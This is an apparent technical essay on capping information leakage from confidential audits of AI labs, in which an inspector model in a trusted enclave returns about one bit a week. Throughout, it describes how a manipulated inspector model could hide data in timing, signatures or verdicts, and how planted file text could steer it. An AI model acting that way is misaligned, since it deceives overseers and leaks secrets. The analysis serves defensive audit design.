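An auditor who asks three yes-or-no questions, choosing each in light of the earlier answers, might prepare seven: one for the first round, two for the second and four for the third. But the session can produce only eight transcripts, or complete series of answers, from "yes, yes, yes" to "no, no, no". The auditor's final guess can depend only on the transcript, so a strategy is a list of eight guesses, and the proof holds with N = 8. If the auditor chooses questions at random, we can treat the random choices as made before the session, and the count is the same.

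With a cap of b bits per period, each period has at most 2ᵇ possible answers, so T periods have at most 2ᵇᵀ possible transcripts. The cap for the whole series is therefore b × T bits. If the caps differ between periods, the total cap is their sum.

*Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* works out an adaptive attacker's best strategy by reasoning backwards from the last step. A lab that relies on the cap can skip this calculation, since the number of transcripts limits every strategy, including the best. Statisticians use the same count when they analyse one dataset repeatedly and let each result suggest the next test. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) shows that k bits of earlier results multiply the probability that the next test misleads by at most 2ᵏ, however the data arose.

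The sum also holds if the lab's code changes every week, and whether or not the box keeps memory between runs. Rowstron's design deletes everything in the box after each session so that one attack can't influence later runs, but this doesn't stop a slow leak. A program with no memory could still read the date and release bit 17 of a key in week 17.

A tighter bound is possible when programs leak less than their caps. *Some Recent Results on Min-Entropy Leakage* (Smith, 2012) gives limits on the leakage of repeated runs and adaptive sequences in terms of the leakage of their parts. Issa and colleagues similarly prove that two outputs together leak at most what the first leaks plus the most that the second can leak once the first is known. A lab could use this result to count a noisy answer as less than a full bit. But the total would then depend on an analysis of each program, whereas anyone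 can check the sum of the caps.

When auditors collude, their caps add. If one has received a bits and another c bits, together they hold one of at most 2ᵃ⁺ᶜ pairs of transcripts, so their joint cap is a + c bits, even if they coordinate their questions as they go along. Parallel boxes work the same way, so ten boxes that each release one bit a week are equivalent to one box that releases ten bits a week. Copies of the same answer count only once, so a lab that publishes its weekly bit to the whole world has still released one bit, because every reader holds the same transcript. If confidentiality were the only concern, a lab would do better to publish one answer to everybody than to let five auditors each ask their own question.

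Rowstron's ticket limits only the questions within one session, so someone has to count the sessions as well. The lab signs every ticket and can keep the count itself, as long as its departments tell each other about the tickets they sign.

### How long a secret lasts

Rowstron's cap of 80 bits a session allows 2⁸⁰ transcripts, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴. For a uniformly random 256-bit key, one session raises the chance of a correct guess from 2⁻²⁵⁶ to at most 2⁻¹⁷⁶, or about one in 10⁵³, so the key is still safe. A rare output could help the attacker more, but the chance that a session leaves the attacker with a better than 2⁻¹³⁶ chance of guessing the key is less than one in a trillion.

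After two sessions the bound is 2⁻⁹⁶, and after three it is 2⁻¹⁶, or one in 65,536. Four sessions allow 320 bits, more than the key contains, so the bound no longer offers any protection. Rowstron's statement that nobody could feasibly reconstruct a 256-bit key is therefore correct for one session, but it remains correct only if the number of sessions is limited.

Rowstron describes a simple attack in which the attacker asks whether the first bit of the key is 1, then the second, and so on. With true/false answers alone, each session yields 40 bits, so six sessions yield 240 and the attacker finishes during the seventh. An attacker who could also get the inspector model to use "unsure" and "error" as code words would read two bits per answer and need 128 questions, the last of them early in the fourth session. The bound stops protecting the key at the same point, so it isn't overly pessimistic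 about a fully corrupted box.

Shorter keys become vulnerable sooner than these numbers suggest. After one 80-bit session, a random 128-bit key may have only 48 unknown bits left. A single guess would still almost certainly fail, but an attacker who has a file encrypted with that key can test guesses offline, and at a billion guesses a second could try all 2⁴⁸ possibilities in little more than three days. The lab has to leave enough unknown bits to make such a search impractical, so a leakage budget that is safe for a 256-bit key can be too large for a 128-bit one. Secrets that people make up are weaker still. If one employee in a thousand uses the most common password, an attacker's best guess has at least a 1/1,000 chance of being right before any leakage, and ten leaked bits are enough to raise the bound on that chance to 1, where it no longer limits the attacker.

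Leaking a secret takes much longer at one bit a week. The table shows the shortest time in which a whole secret could leave the box with certainty, if the program did nothing but leak it and every output carried a full bit of it. The right-hand column assumes one Rowstron session a week, with all four answers in use.

| Secret | Size in bits | At one bit a week | At 80 bits a week |
|---|---|---|---|
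| Random four-digit code | 13.3 | 14 weeks | 1 week |
| Random 128-bit key | 128 | about 2.5 years | 2 weeks |
| Random 256-bit key | 256 | about 4.9 years | 4 weeks |
| Code file of 2,000 characters, 8 bits each | 16,000 | about 307 years | about 3.8 years |
| One trillion 8-bit weights | 8 trillion | about 150 billion years | about 1.9 billion years |

The key sizes are exact, because every bit of a random key is equally hard to predict. The sizes of the code file and the weights are upper limits. Source code is repetitive, and an attacker who knows the programming language and the lab's habits could reconstruct a file from far fewer than 16,000 bits. Weights can also be compressed, but even with tenfold compression they would take 15 billion years to leak.

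How long it would take to leak the weights depends on how much the attacker doesn't already know about them, and the length of the file is only a rough guide to that. Suppose a lab had published its training data and code, the training process gave exactly the same result every time, and the only secret was a 64-bit random seed. The weights would then contain just 64 unknown bits, and the weekly channel could release the seed in about 15 months. The attacker would still have to pay for the entire training run, and a lab that guards its training code is far from this situation. Even so, a lab should count everything it has already disclosed before it decides that a file is too large to leak.

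A lab can easily limit the leakage of keys and passwords by replacing them regularly. If it replaces a random 128-bit key every January, the year's 52 bits leave at least 76 bits' worth of guessing when the key expires. With a 256-bit key, the margin is at least 204 bits. The old answers don't help anyone guess the new key, provided that the lab generates it independently. This remedy doesn't work for secrets that the lab can't replace every year, such as its training method.

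## Timing, errors, signatures and hardware as further ways out

These totals assume that the auditor sees only the answers. The auditor also sees when each answer arrives, how long the message is and usually a signature, and can tell when no answer arrives. If the program in the box can influence any of this, it can send data past the filter. The lab therefore has to count every combination of things the auditor can observe, not just the permitted words.

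When two features can vary independently, their numbers multiply and their bits add. Two permitted words and four possible message lengths make eight combinations, so the cap is three bits. A feature that follows from the answer adds nothing. "Yes" is one letter longer than "no", but an auditor who can read the word learns nothing more from its length. (An outsider who sees only encrypted traffic could learn the answer that way, which is a good reason to pad both words to the same size.)

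Some items to count are easy to overlook. If the auditor pays for the computing, the bill shows roughly how long the program ran. A status page shows when the box restarted. For each item, the lab can check whether anything that happens after the lab's data enter the box could change what the auditor sees. If not, the item is harmless, however much information it contains.

### The time of arrival

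A week has 604,800 seconds. If the weekly bit may arrive in any one of them and the auditor notes which, the timing can carry another log₂ 604,800 bits, or about 19.2. This raises the cap from one bit a week to about 20.2, so a random 256-bit key that would have taken almost five years to leak could leak in 13 weeks.

| Precision of the auditor's clock | Possible times in a week | Extra bits per week |
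|---|---|---|
| Day | 7 | 2.8 |
| Hour | 168 | 7.4 |
| Minute | 10,080 | 13.3 |
| Second | 604,800 | 19.2 |
| Millisecond | 604.8 million | 29.2 |

Coarser timing helps less than one might expect. A box that could release its answer only on the hour, at any hour of the week, would still have a cap of more than eight bits.

Random delays don't solve the problem either. Rowstron describes varying network delays as a natural defence when the inspector model runs remotely. They may well hide small accidental differences, such as the time taken to read one more file. But a program built to send a message can use delays much longer than the noise. If network delays vary by less than ten seconds, the program can choose among moments ten seconds apart. A week has 60,480 such moments, so the choice of one can carry 15.9 bits.

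Timing matters even more in Rowstron's design, where a session has 40 answers. Suppose each answer can take up to 20 minutes and the auditor times it to the second. Four verdicts and 1,200 possible times make 4,800 combinations, or 12.2 bits per answer and about 489 bits per session. That is enough to transmit a 256-bit key, although the verdicts account for only 80 bits.

Rowstron suggests that the box could make the response time constant, for example 20 minutes, but did not implement this. Interactive sessions would become very slow. One of Rowstron's test audits took 85 minutes for 52 questions, and at 20 minutes per question it would have taken more than 17 hours. The delay is acceptable for a weekly audit, because nobody is waiting for an answer before asking the next question.

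The box should therefore send a message of fixed size at a fixed time every week, whatever happens inside. For instance, the plan could require the program to stop by 08:00 on Monday and a separate sender to release the answer at 09:00. The one-hour gap is useful because a program still running at 09:00 might slow the sender by a few milliseconds, and could vary the delay to carry a message. If there is no verdict by 08:00, the sender releases the default value.

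*Ryoan* (Hunt, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) describes a system built on similar principles for people who send private data to online services. In its example, a user wants 23andMe to analyse her health data, and 23andMe passes part of the work to Amazon. She trusts neither company's code, which may try to pass her data to whoever operates the machine. Ryoan runs the code inside TEEs. Once the code has read her data, it can no longer call the operating system, because even the number and size of its file reads could carry a message. Ryoan also pads or cuts every output to a length that depends only on the length of the input.

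Hunt and colleagues describe how Ryoan could use a fixed processing time but leave this to future work, so code running in the prototype can still choose when to finish, once per input. A fixed time would close this channel, but every run would take as long as the slowest. As a compromise, they suggest rounding the running time up to one of a few preset lengths. With eight lengths, the code can leak three bits per input. Even a small leak can add up if the user submits the same file many times, since code with access to random numbers can pick a different bit to leak on each run.

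### Silence and error messages

If the auditor sometimes receives nothing, silence is a third possible output. Each week can then carry log₂ 3 (about 1.58) bits, so a year can carry 82.4 bits instead of 52. A separate sender prevents most of this because it still releases the default value when the program crashes.

Power cuts and network faults will stop some messages anyway, and the lab can't always be sure that the program had nothing to do with them. It can limit the damage by agreeing with the auditor to close the channel at the second missing answer, until an evaluator has visited. The count for one year is then:

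- 2⁵² transcripts with no missing answer
- 52 × 2⁵¹, or 26 × 2⁵², transcripts with one missing answer
- about 25 × 2⁵² transcripts that end at a second missing answer

The total is about 52 × 2⁵², which is 57.7 bits. Tolerating one gap a year therefore costs the lab less than six bits.

Error messages can give the auditor more information than silence does. With 20 error codes besides "yes" and "no", the cap would be about 4.5 bits, so only the lab's own engineers should see the codes.

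In Rowstron's protocol, the box sends each verdict to the lab, which has to countersign it before the auditor gets it. The lab can therefore cause a missing answer by refusing to sign a verdict it dislikes. Counting a missing answer as an outcome, the auditor can observe five outcomes per question, so 40 questions can carry about 93 bits.

### Hidden messages in signatures

The auditor needs to know that an answer came from the box, so the box normally signs it. A signature is a long string of random-looking digits that can hide a message.

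While working on arms treaty verification at Sandia National Laboratories in the US, Gustavus Simmons discovered that signatures can carry hidden data, a route he called a subliminal channel. In 1978, as Simmons (1998) recounts in *The history of subliminal channels*, the US was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The scheme's messages needed signatures that the Soviet Union could verify and the US could not forge. Simmons realised that these signatures could carry extra data that the US could not detect.

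The scheme was very similar to a weekly audit bit. ScienceBlogs (2018), which summarises an earlier account by Simmons, describes a sealed unit in each silo, whose design both countries had agreed on and whose cryptographic module the Soviets had built. The unit would report "missile" or "no missile", with a checksum to prove the report was genuine. Ten hidden bits in each report would have been enough to identify one silo out of 1,000. The National Security Agency accepted that the attack worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent. The US never used the scheme, apparently because of its cost. Some of the history is uncertain because Simmons wrote his account about 20 years later and no longer understood all of his notes.

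Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, explains the principle with a one-bit example. The country that hosts the equipment can decrypt every message and check that it contains only what the two sides agreed. But if each message has two encrypted forms that decrypt to the same text, the sender can convey an extra bit by choosing between them. The host finds nothing wrong with either form, while a receiver who knows about both can see which one was used. In the digital signature schemes Simmons examined, the hidden message could be as long as the open one.

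By 1998, Simmons had estimated that signatures in the most popular schemes could hide a couple of hundred bits each. At 200 bits a week, a 256-bit key would leave the box in two weeks, even if every answer was a plain "yes" or "no". He also warned that any redundant data in a message might hide a channel, including data added to detect or correct errors.

Cryptographers have looked for signatures that cannot carry hidden data. Desmedt, in *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, proposed a system with a proof that it has no subliminal channel, and discussed treaty verification as an application. Simmons (1998), in *Results concerning the bandwidth of subliminal channels*, later asked whether anyone can force the capacity of such a channel to zero.

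A weekly bit has only two possible values, so the lab can avoid most of this problem by having the box sign both possible answers for the week before any lab data enter it. The box stores the two signed messages, and the sender releases one of them after the run. The signatures can't contain data that the box hadn't seen when it made them, so there are still only two possible outputs. This works only if the box starts each week with no memory of earlier weeks, since it could otherwise hide last week's data in this week's signatures.

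Another option is a signature method that allows only one valid signature for each message. If the box signs only the answer, the date and the name of the plan, the answer determines the signature, so the signature adds nothing to the count.

Attestations are also signed messages. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's TEE, the chip signs its reports with ECDSA, a standard method that allows many valid signatures for the same report. The auditor should therefore receive the attestation before the lab's data enter the box.

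### What Rowstron's 80 bits leave out

Rowstron's figure of 80 bits counts only the verdicts, not the signatures or the encrypted log.

The box can't prepare these signatures in advance. Each one covers the question and the lab's countersignature, and the countersignature covers a hash of the inspector model's exchanges with the lab's files so far. A manipulated model could therefore change the signature by choosing to read different files. The prototype uses Ed25519, a common method with 512-bit signatures. If we count every possible signature, the cap is 514 bits per question and more than 20,000 bits per session.

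The real leakage is probably far smaller. Standard Ed25519 software calculates the signature from the key and the message, without random choices that could hide data, and a manipulated model could not easily steer a hash towards a particular value. But the lab then has to rely on a review of the signing code and on the inspector model having no access to the key. The 80-bit bound on the verdicts depends on neither, because it follows from counting four words.

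The log is a bigger exception. It contains all the questions, the model's explanations of its decisions, and the full record of what it read. The box encrypts the log with the lab's public key and gives each side a copy, which the auditor can't read without the lab's help. Still, an auditor who is supposed to learn at most 80 bits leaves with an encrypted copy of every file the model opened, which could be a large part of the training code.

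Only the encryption keeps that copy secret, and the counting bound doesn't cover it. Anyone who steals the lab's private key, or finds a flaw in the encryption ten years later, can read the whole log. The file's size is also an output. If the log can have any length up to about a million bytes, its length alone can carry 20 bits, unless the box pads every log to the same size.

Rowstron has a good reason for keeping a log. A lab could plant instructions to the inspector model in its own files, and the log would preserve the evidence. A lab that held the only copy could delete it, but the second copy could go to a third party that both sides trust instead of to the auditor. Alternatively, the plan could require the lab to keep the log and produce it in a dispute. A lab that then claimed to have lost it would at least look suspicious.

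### Attacks on the hardware

These precautions control what the box sends out, but they don't stop someone from breaking into it. Researchers broke into both Intel and AMD TEEs several times in 2025 and 2026.

Some of these attacks need physical access to install an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a server's memory modules and their slots. TEE.fail, which The Hacker News (2025) reported in October, used one made from ordinary parts for less than $1,000. It extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD servers, including the keys that sign attestations on fully updated machines. The researchers also used stolen keys to defeat the protection on Nvidia's GPUs. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a blockchain research forum, reports that they forged an Intel attestation with nonsensical measurements, which passed at the highest trust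 level.

TEE.fail exploits the way these chips encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the same data at the same address always produce the same ciphertext until the key changes. Someone who watches the memory traffic can therefore recognise repeated values and work out secrets from the pattern.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presents an interposer, a board that drops some of the processor's writes to memory. The memory keeps its old contents, which still decrypt correctly, so the processor can't detect that they are out of date. The researchers used this to forge attestations on Intel's TDX, and they say an attacker can install the board in minutes. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the board costs under $200, but that the attacker also needs software control of the server and that the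 effect on AMD's chips was more limited.

The manufacturers don't plan to fix this in existing chips. In response to TEE.fail, Intel (2025) repeated that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD took the same position and planned no firmware updates, according to the forum post. Both companies gave a similar answer about DDRop. Their responses are consistent with the products' security model, which, as *AMD SEV-SNP* points out, has always trusted whoever hosts the machine not to attack it physically. A proper repair would require new memory-encryption hardware, and *TEE Anchor* considers waiting for it unrealistic as of 2026.

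Other attacks need only control of the server's software, which the host already has. They are more worrying because TEEs are supposed to stop them. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) describes a flaw that lets a malicious host run its own code inside a protected virtual machine. Another attack, Fabricked, gave a host full access to protected memory on AMD servers and could forge attestations. It succeeded every time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. AMD has issued updates for both flaws. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) showed how to extract, using only software, the secret from which AMD's older Milan processors derive their attestation keys.

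An attestation doesn't show where a machine is, either. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attacks that redirect a connection. The client checks a genuine TEE but encrypts its data for a different, malicious machine, so a lab attacked this way would send its training code to that machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack.

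The lab and auditor can reduce these risks by having the plan require recent firmware, exclude chip models with known broken keys, and give the box its own server. One of the StackWarp researchers also advises switching off hyperthreading, which lets one processor core run two programs at once, for especially sensitive work. Above all, the plan should name the individual chips whose attestations count. An attacker then couldn't buy a server, extract its key at home and use it to impersonate the box, because a key stolen from one chip can sign only for that chip.

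### Where to put the box

How much a broken TEE matters to the lab depends on who can get at the machine. If the machine is in the lab's own data centre, only the lab can break into it, and the lab already has its own files. The auditor can't touch the hardware and receives only the weekly message, so the cap can hold even if the TEE is completely broken. The lab can also put its own simple device on the outgoing cable to let through only one fixed-size message each week. The auditor carries the risk in this arrangement, because a lab that breaks the TEE can read any test the auditor wanted to keep secret, and if it can forge attestations, it can make up the answers.

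In a cloud company's data centre, a successful attack by the host would expose everything the box reads, regardless of the filter. Guards, cameras and locked cages make physical attacks harder but don't rule out a rogue employee. Labs that already rent computers to train their models have trusted a cloud company with the same code and weights, so an audit box in the same building adds fairly little risk for them.

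The lab should make sure that whoever writes the program in the box isn't working with the host. Memory encryption hides the data but not which addresses the program uses, and Hunt and colleagues warn that hostile code can vary the pattern of addresses to signal to someone watching the hardware. They could not prevent this without changing the processor. Sending a fixed message at a fixed time doesn't help, because the host is watching the machine rather than the output.

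The auditor's own premises are the worst place for the lab to have the computation run. An auditor with a $200 board and some skill might read the lab's files directly, without needing the weekly bit. A lab that takes the cap seriously should refuse this arrangement with current hardware.

A treaty between rival states would be harder still. Gloria Z thinks that a state holding the chips could extract their keys relatively easily, and that a manufacturer might collude with its own government. States would probably want safeguards that don't depend on one company's chip, such as separately built machines that check each other's results.

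## Why the choice of question matters as much as the number of bits

Even if the hardware works as intended, no side channel remains open, and the auditor receives only one bit a week, the lab can lose a valuable secret in the first week. Suppose it has quietly dropped a research line on which its competitors are spending heavily. Whether it has dropped the line is a yes-or-no question, so one truthful answer reveals the secret, and the guessing bound doesn't rule this out.

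The table compares four secrets under the same cap, assuming in each case that every bit goes towards revealing that secret. A hyperparameter is a setting that engineers choose before training, such as how much each training step changes the weights. The hyperparameter in the table has 64 plausible values, all equally likely.

| Secret | Unknown bits at the start | After one week | After six weeks |
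|---|---|---|---|
| One trillion 8-bit weights | 8 trillion | 8 trillion minus 1 | 8 trillion minus 6 |
| Random 256-bit key | 256 | 255 | 250 |
| Hyperparameter with 64 plausible values | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Whether the lab has dropped a research line | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Fragments of these secrets also differ in value. Six bits of a key or of the weights are useless. But after three weeks an attacker could have narrowed the hyperparameter to eight neighbouring values, and a competitor could try all eight.

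In *When Not All Bits Are Equal* (2014), Alvim, Scedrov and Schneider give the example of a bank record with a 10-digit PIN and a 10-digit telephone number. Leaking either one reveals the same number of bits, but only the PIN is much use to a thief. Conversely, by their count a house address takes 129 bits as a number, street and postcode but 69 bits as GPS coordinates, although both identify the same house. They propose assigning a worth to each part of a secret and to each combination of parts, perhaps in proportion to the harm its disclosure would cause. A combination can be worth far more than its parts, as with an encrypted file and its key, which are each worth little alone.

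### How harmless questions add up

An auditor can learn a hyperparameter more easily than a secret key, because the questions that reveal it can be reasonable. No lab would sign a question about the first bit of its secret key, which is Rowstron's example of a hostile query. But an auditor might have a good reason to ask whether reinforcement learning used more than half of a training run's compute. If the answer is yes, the next question could be whether it used more than three quarters. After six such questions, the auditor knows the share to within about 1.6 percentage points, even though no question looks much worse than the others.

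Some combinations are harder to spot. Shmatikov, in *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides, gives an example with four yes-or-no values that carries over to training runs. Suppose an auditor asks these questions about a secret technique, and the answer is yes each time:

- Did exactly one of runs A, B and D use it?
- Did exactly one of runs B and C use it?
- Did exactly one of runs A and C use it?

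Runs A and B must be alike, because each is the opposite of C. If both had used the technique, the answer about A, B and D would have been no. So neither did, which means that C and D did. Three answers have revealed four facts, though no question asked about one run alone. This doesn't contradict the bound, because an unlikely output can reveal a lot, and three yeses come up only one time in 16 if all 16 combinations are equally likely.

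A hostile auditor may not need to change the signed question, because a manipulated inspector model can make the bit encode a different fact. For example, whenever the files show that the lab has dropped the research line, the model might report that the lab rewarded the chain of thought.

The lab has some chance of noticing a manipulated model, because it can usually find out the true answer to the signed question. If it has never trained on the chain of thought, every "yes" is a false alarm that its engineers will want to trace. But a box that releases "yes" after every crash also produces false alarms when nothing has been manipulated, which makes a manipulated model somewhat harder to detect.

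### One bit of the cheater's choice

Cryptographers have studied a very similar situation. In one common method of secure two-party computation, one party encrypts a calculation step by step, and the other runs it without seeing the intermediate values. The method is fast, but the first party could cheat by encrypting a different calculation. In 2012, protocols that fully prevented such cheating were slower by several orders of magnitude.

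Dual execution, which Mohassel and Franklin proposed in 2006, is a compromise that takes relatively little computation. Alice and Bob run the fast method twice, swapping roles the second time. They then use a secure test to check whether the two results match, and accept the result only if they do. *Going Beyond Dual Execution* (Hazay, shelat and Venkitasubramaniam, 2020) describes how Alice could still cheat by encrypting a calculation that comes out right only if the first bit of Bob's data is 1. She then learns that bit from whether the test passes.

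*Quid-Pro-Quo-tocols* (Huang, Katz and Evans, 2012) proves that a cheater in its two-party protocol can gain at most one bit beyond the agreed result. The proof compares the protocol with an imaginary trusted helper who receives both parties' data, returns the result, and truthfully answers one yes-or-no question from the cheater about the other party's data. Cheating in the real protocol achieves nothing that the cheater couldn't achieve with this helper. The proof therefore limits the cheater to one extra answer but allows any yes-or-no question. A one-bit cap on a box with a hostile inspector model gives the lab the same kind of protection, and the model can still choose which question about the lab's data the bit answers.

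If both answers to the secret question are equally likely, the cheater learns a full bit but fails the test half the time, which alerts the other party. A cheater who asks only whether the data have one particular, unlikely value will rarely get caught but will usually learn little. If the chance of that value is 1 per cent, the average gain is about 0.08 bits. A manipulated inspector model faces a similar trade-off, since it risks discovery whenever the hidden message differs from the true answer to the signed question.

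How much a leaked bit matters depends on the data. Hazay and colleagues point out that one bit can reveal whether an employee earns more than a certain amount, or whether someone carries a gene for a disease. If a party's whole input is a single bit, the cheater learns all of it. But when two parties use such a protocol to generate a random number together, their inputs are just coin tosses, and leaking one bit of them has essentially no effect on security.

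*Richer Efficiency/Security Trade-offs in 2PC* (Kolesnikov, Mohassel and colleagues, 2015) improved dual execution in two ways. One has each party prepare s + 1 encrypted calculations, which reduces a cheater's chance of learning a bit to 2⁻ˢ, or about one in a million with 21 calculations each. The other greatly restricts which yes-or-no facts a cheater can learn.

A lab can limit which facts an audit can reveal by limiting what the box reads. An inspector model that sees only the reward code can't report on customer conversations, however badly someone has manipulated it, unless the code itself contains hints about them. This protection doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of a question. A fixed list of files is safer than Rowstron's limit on the number of requests, because a manipulated model would use its requests to read the most sensitive files. But a box that reads less may miss the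 violation it is checking for.

### Signing, checking and approving questions

If both sides have to sign again for any change of scope, as in *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, the auditor can't narrow down a number by asking about a new threshold each week, because the lab would have to sign each one. Asking the same question repeatedly also reveals little after the first answer if nothing changes. But the signatures fix only the question's wording, so a manipulated model could answer a different question each week under the same signed text.

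A scope check inside the box can vet questions faster than lawyers can, by comparing each with an agreed policy before anything runs. But if it considers one question at a time, it may well pass all three questions about runs A to D. To catch the combination, it would have to work out what each new answer reveals together with the earlier ones. Jonsson and Krokhin (2008) show that this is hard in general, even for well-structured databases. Some classes of question allow a fast check, but for all others, assuming a conjecture about such problems, deciding whether the answers determine a value is coNP-complete, which means that every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. With only one answer a week, computing time may be a smaller obstacle than specifying what to protect, because nobody can list everything a codebase might reveal, as they can for the values in a database.

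Refusals can also leak information. Shmatikov describes an example by the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim, in which a database holds three secret numbers and a checker refuses to answer any question whose answer would reveal one of them. A user asks for the sum and receives 15, then asks for the largest number, and the checker refuses. If the largest number were above 5, the user couldn't tell which of the three it was, and the checker would have answered. So all three must be 5. The checker can prevent this leak by basing each refusal only on the questions and the earlier answers. The user could then predict each refusal and would learn nothing from it.

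The same problem arises if people approve the questions. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*, a guide to auditing with the software PySyft, describes a system in which the lab gives the auditor fake versions of its data. The auditor uses these to write audit code, then submits the code for review. If the lab approves it, the code runs on the real data and the auditor downloads only the answer. The US government's research centres for confidential statistics work similarly. Researchers with special sworn status submit their code and leave without results, and an employee runs the code only after a review.

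A human reviewer may notice a suspicious question that an automatic check would pass. But if a lab answers questions about five research lines and refuses one about a sixth, the refusal reveals a good deal about the sixth. The lab should instead refuse whole categories of question, such as anything about which research lines are active, whatever the true answers are. A lab with a veto can also refuse questions just because the answers would embarrass it, so the auditor should be free to publish a list of refusals. That list gives away no secrets if the refusals don't depend on the data.

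### Charging more for sensitive answers

A lab could also weight answers by sensitivity, so that a harmless answer uses one unit of the yearly budget and a sensitive one uses twenty. *OCELOT* (Xie and Li, 2026) applies a weighted budget to the related problem of AI agents that give out their users' personal data while carrying out tasks. An agent that buys a plane ticket has to tell the airline the passenger's name and date of birth, but a site that compares fares needs neither.

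Before a message leaves the user's machine, a small language model labels the sensitive items and suggests changes, such as replacing an exact value with a coarser one. A deterministic program called the verifier checks the labels and looks up how many bits each item counts as. It then multiplies the total by a factor for the recipient, for example 1 for a service the task requires, 2 for a semi-trusted company and 4 for a hostile one. If, for illustration, the name counts as 1.2 bits and the date of birth as 1.4, the ticket purchase uses 2.6 bits of a 4-bit budget. Sending the same details to a semi-trusted company would use 5.2 bits, so the verifier would block it.

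The verifier records each charge in a tamper-evident ledger and blocks any release that would take the total over the budget. The guarantee that the total stays within the budget follows from simple addition and doesn't depend on the language model. In 22,585 runs, the system never exceeded its budget.

Xie and Li set their leakage estimates by having language models try to infer secrets from the released text, then taking a cautious measure of how well they did. When the same models attacked the system, leakage stayed within the estimate in 96.6 per cent of cases. The figure fell to 92.1 per cent against stronger models held back for testing, and was 89.4 per cent on 200 agent sessions with realistic personal data and human labels. The overshoot against the stronger models averaged only 0.06 bits, and an extra safety margin raised their figure to about 95 per cent. Still, estimates that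 are adequate today may be too low for next year's models, which can be run on everything already released.

Xie and Li argue that no defence can provably limit what an attacker with unlimited computing power and background knowledge will infer. The counting bound does give a provable limit, at least on average over all outputs, but it is useful only because there are so few possible outputs. An agent's messages are ordinary text, which has far too many possible values for counting to help.

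A lab could keep the one-bit cap and add a budget that weights each question by the harm its answer could do. However, the harm from two disclosures isn't always the sum of their separate harms, as the encrypted file and its key show. Xie and Li set a joint weight for pairs of items that someone has declared to be related, but that leaves out the pairs nobody thought of. A manipulated inspector model is a more serious problem, because it can use its answer to a low-weight question to reveal the answer to a high-weight one. To be safe, the lab would have to give every bit the weight of the most damaging yes-or-no fact in anything the box reads. All questions to that box would then have the same weight, and the lab would be back to counting bits. Weights are therefore mainly useful against an auditor who puts intrusive questions to an honest model, or for comparing boxes that read different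 files.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy also limits what an output can reveal, but it protects individual records. *Auditing Private Prediction* (2024) gives the usual definition, which compares a program's outputs on two datasets that differ in one data point. No output may be more than eᵋ times as likely with one dataset as with the other. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and with ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1. A program whose output depends on the data has to make some choices at random to meet this condition.

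Suppose a box holds a million conversations, and an auditor asks whether Maria's mentions a pregnancy. The answer is one bit, so it satisfies the cap, but it reveals something private about Maria. Differential privacy prevents this by limiting how much any one record can affect the answer, and this answer depends entirely on Maria's record. With ε = 0.1, an answer equally reliable for "yes" and "no" could be right at most 52.5 per cent of the time, barely better than a coin toss.

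Now the auditor asks what text most of the conversations begin with. A program could choose at random among all possible texts of 2,000 characters, but strongly favour those that begin many conversations. It can satisfy differential privacy with ε = 0.1 and still print the whole system prompt almost every time, because changing one of a million conversations hardly affects the odds. The one-bit cap prevents the program from printing the whole prompt, which may contain up to 16,000 bits.

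Neither limit keeps secret the fact that the lab has dropped a research line, if the evidence is spread over many records. The fact fits in one bit, and changing any single record would not change the answer.

For questions about users' conversations, a lab could limit both the number of bits and ε. The values of ε add up over repeated answers, much as bits do. A year of weekly answers at ε = 0.1 gives a total of 5.2, so including one person's conversation in the data every week could change the probability of any given series of answers by a factor of up to about 181.

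Differential privacy doesn't suit the weekly question about the chain of thought, at least if each training run counts as a record. The auditor wants to know whether any run rewarded or penalised the chain of thought, so a single run should be able to change the answer. Differential privacy would add enough noise to hide the effect of any single run, which would also hide a violation that occurred in only one.

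### What the questions tell the lab

If the lab has to sign or approve a question, it sees the question first and can prepare for it. A lab that knows in January which question the box will answer all year can make sure the relevant files look right, or move a practice somewhere the question doesn't cover. Even an honest lab may fix what it knows the auditor checks and neglect the rest.

Rowstron's design gives the auditor more secrecy, because the questions go straight to the box. During the session the lab sees each verdict and the inspector model's file requests and searches, and it may be able to guess the questions from them. It can read the questions in the log afterwards, but they can help it prepare only for the next session, since it fixed the files before the first question. But the lab gives up its veto, and it may find out only from the log that half of the 40 questions were about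 its research plans.

As a possible compromise, the lab could review and sign a bank of 20 questions in advance. Each week it first commits to that week's files, and then a random draw that neither side controls picks the question. The lab knows that every question is acceptable but not which one comes next, and a hostile auditor can't use one answer to choose the next question. The draw has to happen before the inspector model sees any data, because if a manipulated model could pick the question itself, its choice could carry another 4.3 bits. The auditor would wait longer for answers, since each question would come up only every 20 weeks on average, but an important question could appear in the bank several times to be drawn more often.

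The auditor could keep the test completely secret if the lab relied on the cap and approved the files that the box reads but not the test itself. That is reasonable if no single yes-or-no fact in those files would do much damage if it leaked. A lab might let an unseen program read the logs of a safety test but not the lab's training code.

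## Whether the answer is true

A secret test makes it harder for the lab to prepare, but the auditor still has to decide whether to believe the result, and the cap doesn't help with that. An auditor who receives "no" every Monday and can't see the files could be getting the wrong answer for three reasons. The lab may have given the box false or incomplete files. The files may be genuine, but the forbidden training may be happening somewhere the box doesn't read. Or the files may contain text that steers the inspector model towards "no".

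### Fixing the files before the questions

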